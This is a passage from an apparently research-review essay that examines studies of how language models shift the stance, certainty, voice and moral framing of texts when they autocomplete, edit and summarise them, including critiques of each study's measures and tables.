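The biggest drop came between flawed heroes and egoists, so the difficulty began with selfishness, well before outright malice. Models had particular trouble portraying deceit and manipulation, and often replaced them with crude aggression. The prompts described each character's traits explicitly, so the odds account would predict little drift. The models tested included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, so this is better evidence about recent systems than most of the work on continuation.

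Yi and colleagues blame safety training, and a comparison with base models would help test this explanation. Villains may also be harder to write, since a convincing liar has to say one thing and want another. The characters at different levels appeared in different situations, so the scores do not show how a model would treat two otherwise similar texts with opposite values.

### The missing direct test

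No published study appears to have given models matched passages with opposed moral stances and measured whether the continuations kept to those stances. Such a test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could collect letters for and against the park fines, cut each one after a sentence, a paragraph or half its length, and have both the base and tuned versions of a model finish it many times. The letters' real endings would provide a baseline, because human writers also sometimes concede a point or change direction.

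Cutting the letters off at several points would help separate the explanations. Drift from a majority prior should shrink as the model sees more of the letter, while softening from tuning would probably persist even when the model has seen most of the letter. If a base model is inventing replies, its changes of view should cluster where a letter could plausibly end.

### When the continuation enters someone else's text

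Autocomplete tools put the model's continuation directly into a person's writing. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, studied this with 60 Indian and 58 American participants. Everyone wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and an email asking a boss for leave. Randomly chosen participants saw GPT-4o suggestions of up to ten words whenever they paused.

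About 53% of the text that Indians wrote with the tool came from accepted suggestions, compared with 42% for Americans. The average cosine similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Software that guessed the writer's country from the essay was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, so the loss of Indian foods and festivals cannot be the whole explanation.

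To see which group moved toward the other, Agarwal and colleagues compared essays written with the tool in one country to essays written without it in the other. Suggestions brought Indian essays closer to unassisted American essays by 0.22 standard deviations, and American essays closer to unassisted Indian essays by 0.12. Both effects are small, so the evidence that the two groups' writing became more alike is stronger than the evidence that one group moved toward the other.

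The suggestions had less effect on what people chose to write about. The first food GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Sushi appeared in three Indian essays written with the tool and in none written without it, but the share of writers who chose Christmas hardly changed (5 of 36, compared with 3 of 24). The differences were clearer in the details. One person writing about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who used the suggestions, also mentioned lamps but added family gatherings, gifts and a time "filled with happiness and warmth".

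In a preliminary check, GPT-4o began with Western suggestions and switched to Indian ones when the text already contained Indian context, much as the odds account predicts. But writers had to supply that context themselves. No Indian participant ended up writing about the first celebrity GPT-4o suggested, and some had to type much of a name before it suggested the person they had in mind.

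## Does editing change what a text argues?

An editing model receives the whole source text. According to the odds account in the previous section, a complete letter should leave almost no doubt about which side its writer takes, so the model's prior about the issue should have little influence. But unlike a model continuing a text, an editing model also replaces the writer's own sentences. Any new wording can alter the argument, and a writer who only wanted better prose may not check for that.

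### Essays written with a model's help

Abdulhai and colleagues ran one experiment on writing and another on editing. In the first, 100 native English speakers in the United States wrote essays on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" The researchers randomly assigned 45 to write alone and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o-mini, to use however they liked. Of those 55, 28 had the model write less than 40% of the essay or none of it, and the other 27 were heavy users.

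GPT-4o then labelled each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than in the control group. Shares of 71% and 42%, for example, would differ by about that much, and in groups of this size they would produce roughly the reported test result (t = 2.44, p = 0.017).

Participants chose how much to use the model, so this comparison is not fully randomised. People without a strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let a model write for them. The questionnaire before the task covered attitudes to AI and writing but not views on money, so it can't show whether anyone's stance changed. One light user pasted in a draft and asked how to make it clearer. The final essay is balanced, but the user had already written in the draft that the answer "may depend" on other things in a person's life.

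A fairer comparison would set all 55 people who had access to the model against the 45 who did not. Of the heavy users' essays, 71% were neutral, compared with 42% of the control group's. If the light users matched the control group, 56% of the essays from everyone with access would be neutral. The gap would shrink from 29 percentage points to 14, and with 100 participants chance could fairly easily produce a gap that size.

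The labels are another weak point, because many people gave conditional answers. One control essay argues that money brings happiness when it pays for food, safety or medicine, but not when someone spends it to look wealthy. A judge could reasonably label that essay "for" or "neutral". If GPT-4o tends to choose "neutral" when the prose is more measured, some of the difference would come from tone.

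Heavy users rated their essays as less creative than the control group did, and much less in their own voice. Yet they were about as satisfied with their essays as the control group was, so user complaints aren't a reliable sign of the problem.

### Eighty-six essays on self-driving cars

The second experiment starts from a source text, so changes can be seen directly. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote opinion pieces for or against self-driving cars, then revised them after experts commented on the drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model (the paper lists both version 3.5 and version 4.5). They used the students' own second drafts as the baseline.

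The researchers made five kinds of request, and the names they gave them can mislead.

| Name | What the prompt asked for |
|---|---|
| General | Revise the essay |
| Minimal | Rewrite the essay at a similar length |
| Grammar | Revise the essay for grammar |
| Completion | Treat the text as a first paragraph and write the rest |
| Expansion | Add detail and depth |

The "minimal" prompt limits only the length, so a model could follow it and still replace every sentence. Claude's edits changed more vocabulary under this prompt than under the general one (average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.57 versus 0.48).

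The next table compares the students' revisions with the models' general revisions.

| Measure | Students | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Word divergence from the first draft | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.48 for Claude, nearly three times the students' level for GPT-5-mini |
| Pronouns | Usually under 5% change | Down 40 to 60% |
| Adjectives | Usually under 5% change | Up 57 to 90% |
| Positive words | Usually under 5% change | Up 37 to 54% |
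| Negative words | Usually under 5% change | Up 24 to 38% |

The embeddings show the same contrast. The students' revisions moved their essays a short distance in many directions, while all three models' revisions moved them further, mostly in the same direction, and into a region that contained no student essay.

These effects are large and consistent, but they concern style and vocabulary. Positive and negative words both became more common, which doesn't favour either side of the debate. The shared direction in the embeddings may also reflect style, since all the models cut pronouns and added adjectives.

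Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models significantly alter meaning even when asked only for grammar edits. But the models in that condition also received the experts' comments, which covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. These comments gave the models some reason to change the content. Without them, the grammar edits moved the embeddings by 0.012 instead of 0.033 for Gemini, and by 0.013 instead of 0.042 for GPT-5-mini. Most of the shift therefore seems to come from the comments.

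### When the conclusion changes

None of these measurements show how often a model changed an essay's conclusion. The evidence for that consists of examples.

The most striking example comes from a grammar edit by Claude. A student had written that the "perks" of self-driving cars do not outweigh the "persistent cons", so perhaps America is not ready for them. In Claude's version, the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, and America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. Claude reversed the student's reason but kept a version of the conclusion, so the reason no longer supports it. Claude also removed the "perhaps".

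The paper also prints several essays in full, with all five of GPT-5-mini's edits. The table summarises where two of them end up.

| Version | Essay by a wary driver | Essay by a critic |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Wary of self-driving cars, would not buy one | They will hinder society more than they help |
| Student's own revision | Society should not popularise them | Unchanged |
| Grammar | Wary, would not buy one | Probably a hindrance in the near term, but testing should continue |
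| Minimal | Wary, would not buy one | Serious trade-offs, so better not to rush |
| General | Supports careful development, would not buy one yet | The harms outweigh the benefits |
| Completion | Supports regulated use, would not buy one yet | The risks currently outweigh the benefits |
| Expansion | Favours a cautious, regulated introduction | The risks outweigh the benefits |

The broader requests changed the wary driver's essay from a personal refusal to conditional support. The student's own revision moved in the opposite direction, from not wanting such a car to opposing them for everyone, and added arguments about lost jobs and inattentive passengers. An essay's position can therefore really change even when its arrow in an embedding plot is short.

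The critic's essay is an exception to the pattern. The two requests that sound narrowest produced the mildest endings, while the edits made under broader requests kept its verdict. GPT-5-mini's grammar edit also went beyond correcting grammar by adding a new argument that AI handles drivers' split-second decisions poorly.

Abdulhai and colleagues think that the edits move essays toward supporting self-driving cars. In a third example that fits this view, a student listed arguments on both sides before supporting the cars, and GPT-5-mini's general revision dropped most of the arguments against. If edits make supporters' essays more one-sided and opponents' essays milder, they move the essays toward support rather than neutrality, unlike the edits to the essays about money. A prior in favour of self-driving cars would explain that. But the researchers chose the examples, and three essays can't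 establish a trend across all 86.

A stance transition table for all the edited essays is still missing. The researchers already had a judge that labelled the stances of the happiness essays, so making one would take fairly little work. The table would need a scale with several degrees, since most of the changes above are from firm opposition to mild opposition. Asking each model for essays on self-driving cars with no source text would also help show whether its essays favour them anyway.

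### Personal narratives

In *Voice Under Revision*, Tom van Nuenen had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 true stories from Reddit posts, oral histories and other sources, averaging 244 words each. Each model received three requests for every story: to improve it while preserving its meaning, to rewrite it, and to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone.

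The study measures each change with Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between the average scores of the originals and the rewrites, divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The table gives the average size of the change across the 13 measures of style.

| Model | Improve | Rewrite | Improve, preserving voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
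| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 |

Leaving out the word "improve" made little difference overall. Asking the models to keep the author's voice reduced the average effect by 32%, but the three models still differed greatly. Claude changed the stories more with this request than GPT-5.4 did with the plain one.

With the careful request, contractions almost completely stopped disappearing, and the increases in emotional words and word length fell by about 55%. The loss of first-person pronouns and function words (such as "the" and "of") shrank by only about 10 to 15%. Five other measures describe how narrators present their experience.

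| Change in the rewrites | Improve | Improve, preserving voice |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer clauses about actions and perceptions | −0.31 | −0.01 |
| More abstract nouns | +0.58 | +0.14 |
| More phrases of hindsight, such as "looking back" | +0.49 | +0.33 |
| Fewer phrases such as "I walked" | −0.29 | −0.20 |
| Fewer causal words, such as "because" | −0.47 | −0.39 |

Van Nuenen suggests that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it removes. Some of the results fit this, but several do not. The models removed contractions and action clauses, and the careful request restored both. The models also added phrases of hindsight, and two thirds of that effect remained with the careful request. Vocabulary was still 35% more diverse than in the originals, compared with 53% under the plain request.

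The causal words matter most for arguments. If the park letter lost its "because", readers might no longer see why the writer objects to the fines. But a rewrite can express a cause without such a word, so this count doesn't prove that the rewrites removed reasons.

Van Nuenen thinks the rewrites kept the meaning of the originals, because the cosine similarity between the two averaged 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs. Abdulhai and colleagues used the same family of small embedding models, MiniLM, as evidence that meaning changed. They reached opposite conclusions partly because they chose different baselines. A rewrite will be closer to its source than an unrelated story is, but it may still be further away than the author's own revision would have been. Embeddings also handle negation poorly, so neither comparison can establish whether a particular claim or value survived.

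One of the printed examples contains a change in values. The writer, who loves keeping people happy, became worried when a stranger online changed their name to "disgusting trash". The writer messaged the stranger and was delighted to have made someone's day better. Claude was asked to preserve the writer's voice, but its version explains that the concern did not come from "friendship or obligation" and that the feeling afterwards was "not proud, not accomplished". The original never mentions obligation or pride. The new version gives the writer a more modest and more carefully examined motive, which some readers would admire more. Claude's rewrites also resembled one another more when it was told to preserve the author's voice than when it wasn't.

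Other work suggests that editing need not impose a standard machine style. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, had three open models edit 1,000 human-written documents in response to 31 prompts, giving 273,420 edited texts for analysis. Vocabulary was much more varied in text that models wrote from scratch than in human text, but only slightly more varied in edited text. Entropy, which measures how evenly a text spreads its word use, moved in opposite directions in the two kinds of machine text. The models were older than van Nuenen's, and the prompts set target amounts of editing, so the studies don't directly conflict. But the results are a reason not to assume that an editing model pulls a text toward what it would have written itself.

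### How certain the writer sounds

An edit can keep a claim but change how firmly the writer makes it. Changing "the council should repeal the bylaw" to "the council might consider repealing the bylaw" leaves the writer in favor of repeal but turns a demand into a suggestion.

Belem and colleagues measured how often language models change the degree of certainty expressed in scientific findings and in sentences from radiology reports. When five models paraphrased the findings, the certainty changed in 38% to 64% of outputs. When the models rewrote the findings as news, it changed in 44% to 75%. The judge used for these comparisons also found a change in 24% of news versions by human writers, though those had different editorial aims. The models' rates were lower for the radiology sentences, at 13% to 38%.

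Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. One report gave a lung disease as a possible explanation for an unusual space behind the breastbone, and the paraphrase attributed the space to the disease. Tentative findings had more room to become more certain, but that explains only part of the imbalance, since Claude Haiku 4.5 and a small Gemini model also raised the certainty of about 20% of the scientific findings that were already confident.

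The study also includes a rare direct test of whether a model's prior causes such changes. Belem and colleagues asked the models whether they believed each scientific claim, then checked whether the models strengthened the claims they believed and weakened the others. They found no meaningful relationship (a correlation of about −0.1), so the models do not appear to have been editing the findings to fit their own opinions. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned the confident style of science journalism, or that preference optimisation may have rewarded decisive answers, but they can't tell which from this experiment.

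It is unclear whether this applies to moral and political claims. In the essays on self-driving cars, Claude removed a "perhaps" while GPT-5-mini added a "likely", so editing can make an opinion sound more or less certain.

Kaliutau's experiment, described earlier, tested whether judges noticed a planted change of certainty, so its approval rates measure how often a checker misses a change, not how often an editor makes one. The planted changes included 40 to words such as "may", 29 to frequency or quantity, and 11 to precision, such as replacing "roughly 1.5 percent" with "exactly 1.5 percent". The source passages came from a competition to identify which language model had written a text, so they were not human writing either.

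In a small side check on editing, an assistant who could not see the judges' verdicts read 24 of the passages reworded by Gemma 4 31B. The model had been told to keep every factual claim and qualification, but the assistant found a possible unplanned change in 20 of the 24 rewrites. This only weakly suggests that unplanned changes are common, because the check used one reader and one fairly small model.

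One passage shows how such a change can affect values. The original makes the gentle point that much of what people "know" depends on the knowledge of others. In Gemma's version, people's "perceived expertise" is "merely a byproduct" of others' hidden labour. Both describe the same dependence, but the original encourages humility, while Gemma's version sounds closer to an accusation.

### Do narrower requests help?

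All three studies that compared requests found that careful wording reduced the changes. The table shows by how much.

| Study | Broader request | Narrower request | What fell | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Rewrite at a similar length | Revise for grammar | Embedding shift | 80 to 90% |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Grammar, with expert comments | Grammar, without comments | Embedding shift | 64 to 69% |
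| *Voice Under Revision* | Improve | Improve, preserving voice | Average effect on style | 32% |
| Belem and colleagues | Rewrite as news | The same, preserving meaning and certainty and adding nothing unsupported | Rewrites with changed certainty | 35% |
| Belem and colleagues | Paraphrase | The same, with those three limits | Rewrites with changed certainty | 21% |

The first two rows cover only GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the measures differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is wide. A request that limits what the model may change seems to work better than one that lets it rewrite everything while preserving some quality. The earlier results on hostile messages are consistent with this: asking Llama to keep the exact tone helped only partly, and it still changed over a third of the words.

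Asking models to preserve certainty made increases and decreases about equally common. The average bias nearly vanished, but about 40% of the rewrites still had the wrong degree of certainty. Opposite errors cancel out in the average, which doesn't help a writer who is editing a single letter.

Even when asked only to correct grammar, a model may change sentences that were already correct. Researchers who study grammar correction call this overcorrection. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) describes a method that generates several corrections of the same text with one model and votes on each edit. Voting should filter out a change that the model makes only occasionally, such as replacing "cruel" with "harsh" in one version out of three, but it can't remove a change that the model makes every time.

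*Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) tests a simpler method, giving six commercial models and one open model detailed instructions to correct errors while keeping the original phrasing. Sending sentences in batches, initially done to save time and money, also consistently improved the corrections. Both studies are about grammar, so whether these methods protect a text's argument is untested.

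A writer can get the same protection by asking for a list of suggested corrections and accepting them one at a time. This takes longer, but a reversed reason like the one in Claude's grammar edit is much easier to spot in a list than in a polished page.

Stronger models don't reliably solve the problem. When Belem and colleagues compared model sizes within each family on news rewriting, the rate of changed certainty fell from 75% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.7. It fell only from 75% to 70% between two Gemini models and rose from 44% to 46% between GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4. None of these experiments included the strongest models of December 2026. Even the most recent, Kaliutau's from 24 and 25 November 2026, used small or fast models. The students' essays are public, so researchers could give them to a current model with a plain grammar request and no expert comments, then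 count how many conclusions change.

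## Do summaries keep the author's position?

Summarising a letter, unlike editing it, requires leaving out most of its sentences, so some loss of values is unavoidable. It is harder to say whether models lose more than a human summariser would, and whether they lose more of one side's values than the other's.

### Changing values without a false statement

A summary can be accurate and still differ in tone from its source. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 US political news articles. The summaries came from the tools built into Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser in February and March 2026. On average, the articles supported 83% of a summary's sentences and contradicted only 2.5%. But for 56% of the articles that expressed anger, the summary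 expressed less anger or none.

A summary can change the author's position just by leaving things out. A summary of the park letter that mentions the shops' lost trade but not the shortage of shelter beds contains nothing false. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (also titled *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*), found that summaries resembled the first third of a text slightly more than the rest, so they may be more likely to lose a verdict that comes at the end. In one of their examples, a customer praises a tablet at some length but returns it because it has too little storage. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary gets the customer's decision right but misrepresents the balance of the review, with one clause of praise and four complaints, and the label changed from neutral to negative.

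A model can also swap a loaded word for a plain one. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) gives the example of "deeply concerning", which a model may replace with a bare statement of fact.

Paraphrasing a quotation can also understate the speaker's position. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) discusses an article that quotes NGOs condemning an American climate plan. "The NGOs criticized the US plan" would be accurate, but it would not tell readers how strongly they objected. In the study's test articles, quotations made up 9% of the text but contained 16% of the morally loaded words.

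Finally, a model can add a judgement, as in the "growing scandal" over South African meat in the first section.

### Do half of all summaries change side?

The best-known early figure comes from *P^3SUM*, in which Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) reported that more than half of summaries altered the political stance of a news article. They had two GPT-3.5 models from OpenAI and four older systems summarise 500 articles, then used a classifier to label every article and summary as left, centre or right. They also labelled the human-written summaries that come with two standard news collections.

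| Summaries by | Moved left | Same label | Moved right |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 23% | 44% | 33% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 17% | 41% | 45% |
| PEGASUS | 31% | 45% | 24% |
| BART | 14% | 41% | 42% |
| BRIO | 12% | 39% | 49% |
| T5 | 13% | 38% | 48% |
| People (CNN/Daily Mail) | 34% | 43% | 23% |
| People (XSum) | 9% | 39% | 52% |

(The published figures for GPT-3.5-turbo add up to 104%, and those for BART to 96%.)

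In the last two rows, human-written summaries received a different label from the original text about as often as machine-written ones did, in 57% and 61% of cases respectively. Liu and colleagues conclude that the human summaries are biased too, and that models may learn this bias from them. In one test, GPT-3.5-turbo was more likely to shift a summary to the right after seeing an example that did so. But a classifier that often mislabels short texts would also produce similar rates for human and machine summaries.

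There are good reasons to doubt the classifier. The paper doesn't report the classifier's accuracy. *POLITICS* (2022), which introduced it, reports an average F1 score of 0.75 on news articles and 0.68 on YouTube comments. It also reports better performance on longer texts, so the classifier may be less accurate on summaries than on full articles. If it were right 75% of the time on both, the noise calculation from earlier implies that it would report a false change in 41% of cases, even for a perfectly faithful summariser. If its accuracy fell to 60% on summaries, it would do so in 50% of cases.

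Some of the printed labels also look wrong. The classifier gave a right-wing label to a summary that reports a call for EU governments to do more for refugees, and to the sentence "Biden must confront the pandemic, rebuild the economy and address climate change". Many of the CNN/Daily Mail articles are not about politics, so their labels may mean very little.

The paper's main contribution is a method for keeping the stance. P3Sum uses a diffusion model, which starts with random noise in place of a whole summary and refines it over 1,000 steps. At each step the classifier reads the current draft, which would be hard with an ordinary language model because that writes one word after another. Let *S* be the draft, stored as a score for every possible word at every position, and let *y* be the article's stance. If *f*(*y* | *S*) is the classifier's score for that stance, the method replaces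 *S* with

*S* + λ∇*f*(*y* | *S*).

The gradient ∇*f* is the change in word scores that would raise *f* fastest, and λ scales that change. Steering raised the share of summaries with the right label from 34% to 54% on political news, from 40% to 55% on CNN/Daily Mail and from 52% to 55% on XSum. The best rival systems scored 54%, 49% and 53%. Telling other models to respect the article's political bias had mixed results, raising Llama 2's score on XSum from 43% to 52% but lowering Vicuna's from 53% to 46%.

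The same classifier steered the summaries and scored them, so a summary could score well without keeping the argument. People who checked 150 of P3Sum's summaries judged that 59% kept the article's stance, which is close to the automatic score, and that only 49% were faithful to the facts. So summaries do lose the author's stance, at least when they come from a small model that often gets the facts wrong. Liu and colleagues report no human check for the GPT models.

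### Drift toward neutral

As with the park letters earlier, a judge that errs equally often on sources and summaries won't make the summaries seem to drift in one direction. A large imbalance between changes toward neutral and changes away from it therefore suggests that the drift is real.

Alessa and colleagues had four models summarise 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini labelled each text as positive, neutral or negative, so the labels measure sentiment rather than political stance.

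| | Positive to neutral | Negative to neutral | Neutral to positive | Neutral to negative | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviews** | | | | | |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.4% | 3.9% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.2% | 3.7% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 21.2% | 6.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 4.0% |
| **Interviews** | | | | | |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.9% | 11.2% | 2.9% | 8.6% | 0.2% |
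| Llama-3-8B | 2.3% | 8.9% | 2.6% | 8.0% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.3% | 9.9% | 2.0% | 7.7% | 0.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 2.4% | 13.1% | 2.6% | 7.3% | 0.8% |

GPT-4o-mini's labels matched customers' star ratings for 92% of reviews. If it independently mislabeled 8% of reviews and 8% of summaries, even a faithful model would seem to change 15% of labels, which is almost exactly the rate for GPT-3.5-turbo and the two Llama models. But the changes are too lopsided to be only labeling errors. When GPT-3.5-turbo summarized reviews, 11.3% of the labels changed to neutral, while 3.1% changed from neutral to something else. For the interviews, the figures were much closer, at 13.1% and 11.5%, so there is little sign of a drift toward or away from neutral. Complete reversals, like GPT-3's summary of the Australian gun law, were rare.

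Asking models to keep the sentiment the same did not reliably help. It lowered the rate of sentiment change for Llama-3-8B on interviews from 21.9% to 21.0%, but raised it for Llama-3.2-3B on reviews from 14.9% to 24.0%.

The browser study has better evidence on politics. GPT-5.2 rated each article and summary on a five-point scale from far left to far right. On average across the three browsers, 28% of the left-leaning articles and 33% of the right-leaning ones got a more neutral summary, while 5% of the neutral articles got a summary that leaned one way. In a typical browser, about 1,650 summaries were more neutral than their articles and about 440 were less neutral.

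Xia and colleagues had no human-written summaries for comparison, so some of the softening may be what anyone does when shortening an article. They also can't tell whether it comes from the models or from the browser companies' instructions to the models. The results don't rule out a majority prior either, because neutral was the most common position, at 61% of the articles.

### Why the rates run from 15% to over 50%

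The browser summaries have a rate of about 15% when counted in the same way as the others, excluding any that became more partisan than their source.

| Study | Source texts | Labels | Changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, six systems | News | Left, centre, right | 55 to 62% |
| Liu and colleagues, human summaries | News | Left, centre, right | 57 to 61% |
| Alessa and colleagues | Interviews | Positive, neutral, negative | 22 to 26% |
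| Alessa and colleagues | Product reviews | Positive, neutral, negative | 15 to 16%, but 35% for Phi-3-mini |
| Xia and colleagues | Political news | Five points from left to right | About 15% |

The labels probably explain most of the gap between the top and bottom of this table. In a check on 25 articles and their 75 summaries, GPT-5.2's ideological labels matched human ones 80% of the time. If its errors were independent, about a third of the summaries would falsely appear to change the article's ideology, which is more than the study found in total. So GPT-5.2 must often have made the same mistake on an article and its summary. The older classifier seems to have been much less consistent between long and short texts.

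The overall rate also depends on the mix of source texts. Most articles in the browser study were neutral, and these rarely changed when summarized. With only partisan articles, the rate would have been about 31%, which is the better figure for someone wondering how a summary might change their opinion piece.

Models differ as well. Phi-3-mini changed more than twice as many reviews as the other three models, with the same judge and texts. Edge softened 53% of right-leaning articles, compared with 28% for Chrome and 19% for Comet. The strongest models of December 2026 are newer than any of these systems.

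### Does one party lose more?

Xia and colleagues also labelled each text's stance toward the two main American parties.

| Article's stance | Articles | Share with a milder summary |
|---|---|---|
| For Democrats | 752 | 35% |
| Against Democrats | 2,136 | 33% |
| For Republicans | 835 | 41% |
| Against Republicans | 4,203 | 23% |

Pro-Republican articles lost their stance most often and anti-Republican articles least often. Xia and colleagues suggest that this may reflect how the articles express their views. Praise often depends on adjectives, for example, while a report of criminal charges is damaging even in plain words. Edge's summaries also softened right-leaning articles more often than left-leaning ones (53% against 34%), but the other two browsers' summaries softened both about equally often.

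Pro-Republican articles were more likely to become milder when summarized, but there were so many more anti-Republican articles that more of them became milder in total. About 950 anti-Republican articles did, compared with about 340 pro-Republican ones. Someone who read only the summaries would therefore see less hostility toward Republicans than someone who read the articles.

An earlier study found a lean toward Democrats. Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, gathered 20,344 US news articles on five contested issues. Four models summarised each article three times: once with no political instruction, once from a pro-Democratic viewpoint and once from a pro-Republican one. The researchers then trained classifiers to tell the default summaries from each partisan set. Their index is

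*P* = (accuracy against the Democratic set) − (accuracy against the Republican set),

so a negative number means that the default summaries were harder to tell apart from the Democratic ones. The table gives *P* in percentage points.

| Issue | LLaMA-7B | Mistral-7B | PaLM 2 | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −4.3 | −3.5 | −2.4 | −1.0 |
| Gun control | −5.2 | −1.1 | −9.5 | +1.3 |
| Healthcare | −6.1 | −2.8 | −4.1 | +0.8 |
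| Immigration | −5.7 | −3.0 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −3.0 | −1.9 | −2.8 | −0.5 |

The direction is fairly consistent, but the average is only −2.8 points. The classifiers barely beat guessing in either comparison, with average accuracies of about 55% and 58%.

A bigger problem is that the index doesn't compare summaries with their articles. If the articles leaned Democratic, faithful summaries would too, and would score below zero. The index would also be negative if the models exaggerated more when writing for Republicans. The study is reasonable evidence of where the default summaries sit between two partisan versions, but it can't show that the models changed the articles' slant.

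Other results differ on whether summaries shift articles left or right. In the table from *P^3SUM*, five of the six systems moved articles to the right more often than to the left. But when Liu and colleagues looked only at centrist political articles, most of the language models moved them left. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) gave 13 open models groups of articles from left, centre and right outlets, and the combined summaries under-represented the centre. However, choosing between several articles is a different task from condensing one. For single articles, the drift toward neutral is the best-supported pattern, and the differences between parties depend on the product and the measure.

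### Framing that is present and framing that survives

A summary with little framing is not necessarily faithful to its source. Pastorino and Moosavi estimated how often 27 systems used framing in one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. Human writers framed about 53% of political stories and 31% of health and science stories. Nearly all the larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude, framed political stories more often than the human writers did, and many also did so for health and science. Models trained on this collection framed less than their counterparts without that training.

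The benchmark has no label for the article itself. A summary of the park letter that kept the word "cruel" would count as framed, and a bland one might not, so the less faithful summary would get the lower framing rate. The benchmark also compares a model's sentence with a human writer's, whereas the browser study compares a summary with its source. This explains how the larger models can frame more than people do while browser summaries tone down the news.

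The scores also differ less between systems than the raw labels do, because Pastorino and Moosavi correct for the labelling errors mentioned in the first section. They count each summary labelled "framed" as 0.778 and each of the others as 0.163, so a system with no summaries labelled "framed" would still score 16%.

Liscio and colleagues directly measured how well summaries preserve the moral framing of news articles. They took articles in which people had marked the morally loaded words, and used five kinds of prompt to ask three open models for summaries of up to 200 words. Llama-3-70B did best on the automatic measures, so people judged its summaries of 60 articles. Crowd workers highlighted the morally framed passages in an article and rated from 1 to 5 how well the summary preserved each one. Eight media and communication experts rated whole summaries of 24 of the articles.

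| Prompt | Moral words kept | Quotations | Crowd rating | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise | 5.9 | 1.2 | 3.15 | 2.83 |
| Preserve the moral framing | 6.5 | 1.3 | 3.22 | 3.46 |
| List the moral words, then keep them | 7.3 | 4.0 | 3.20 | 3.67 |
| Keep the words that people marked | 10.0 | 3.3 | 3.33 | 3.71 |
| Keep the words that a classifier found | 8.8 | 3.4 | 3.40 | 3.96 |

The experts rated the plain summaries clearly lowest, but with so few articles, the differences between the other four prompts could be due to chance. The crowd workers saw smaller gains, and only the last two prompts beat the plain one by more than chance would explain. The automatic quality scores hardly changed when the prompt supplied a list of words, so keeping the moral language seems to lower quality very little.

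Summaries that kept more moral words did not always keep more of the framing. Crowd ratings did not correlate significantly with the number of moral words kept. Using the words that people had marked preserved the most moral words, but did no better than using the classifier's list, even though the classifier's F1 was only 0.47. Liscio and colleagues suggest that trying to fit in too many marked words may displace the main points.

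The word lists may have helped partly because they led to more quotations. All three prompts that used a list roughly tripled the number of quotations, to nearly the 4.3 in an average article. A quotation keeps the strong word and shows whose judgement it is. For example, a summary of the park letter could say "the writer calls the fines 'cruel'". If a summary called the climate plan reckless without attributing the word, readers would take the campaigners' opinion for the journalist's.

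Asking a model to look for moral framing can lead it to add moral language to neutral passages. When the experts explained why they preferred one summary to another, they complained of this in 14% of their remarks about the "preserve the moral framing" prompt and 23% of those about the prompt that had the model list the words itself. The figure was under 3% for both the plain prompt and the classifier's list. The usual complaint about the plain prompt was lost framing, at 58% of remarks.

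### When the text leaves its moral unstated

Stories often leave their values for the reader to infer, so a model's prior can have more influence on its interpretation. Wu and Piper translated plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, into 14 languages. For each story in each language, three people wrote down the moral, giving 588 morals in total. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did the same task, prompted to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country.

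The morals that GPT-4o and Gemini drew from the stories were closer to a typical person's, measured by embedding similarity, than two people's morals were to each other. But the models' morals varied much less between languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o mentioned justice in 12 of the 14 languages, and Gemini in 7. The models also favoured values that were common in the human answers, such as security and benevolence, and gave less space to rarer ones, such as power and pleasure.

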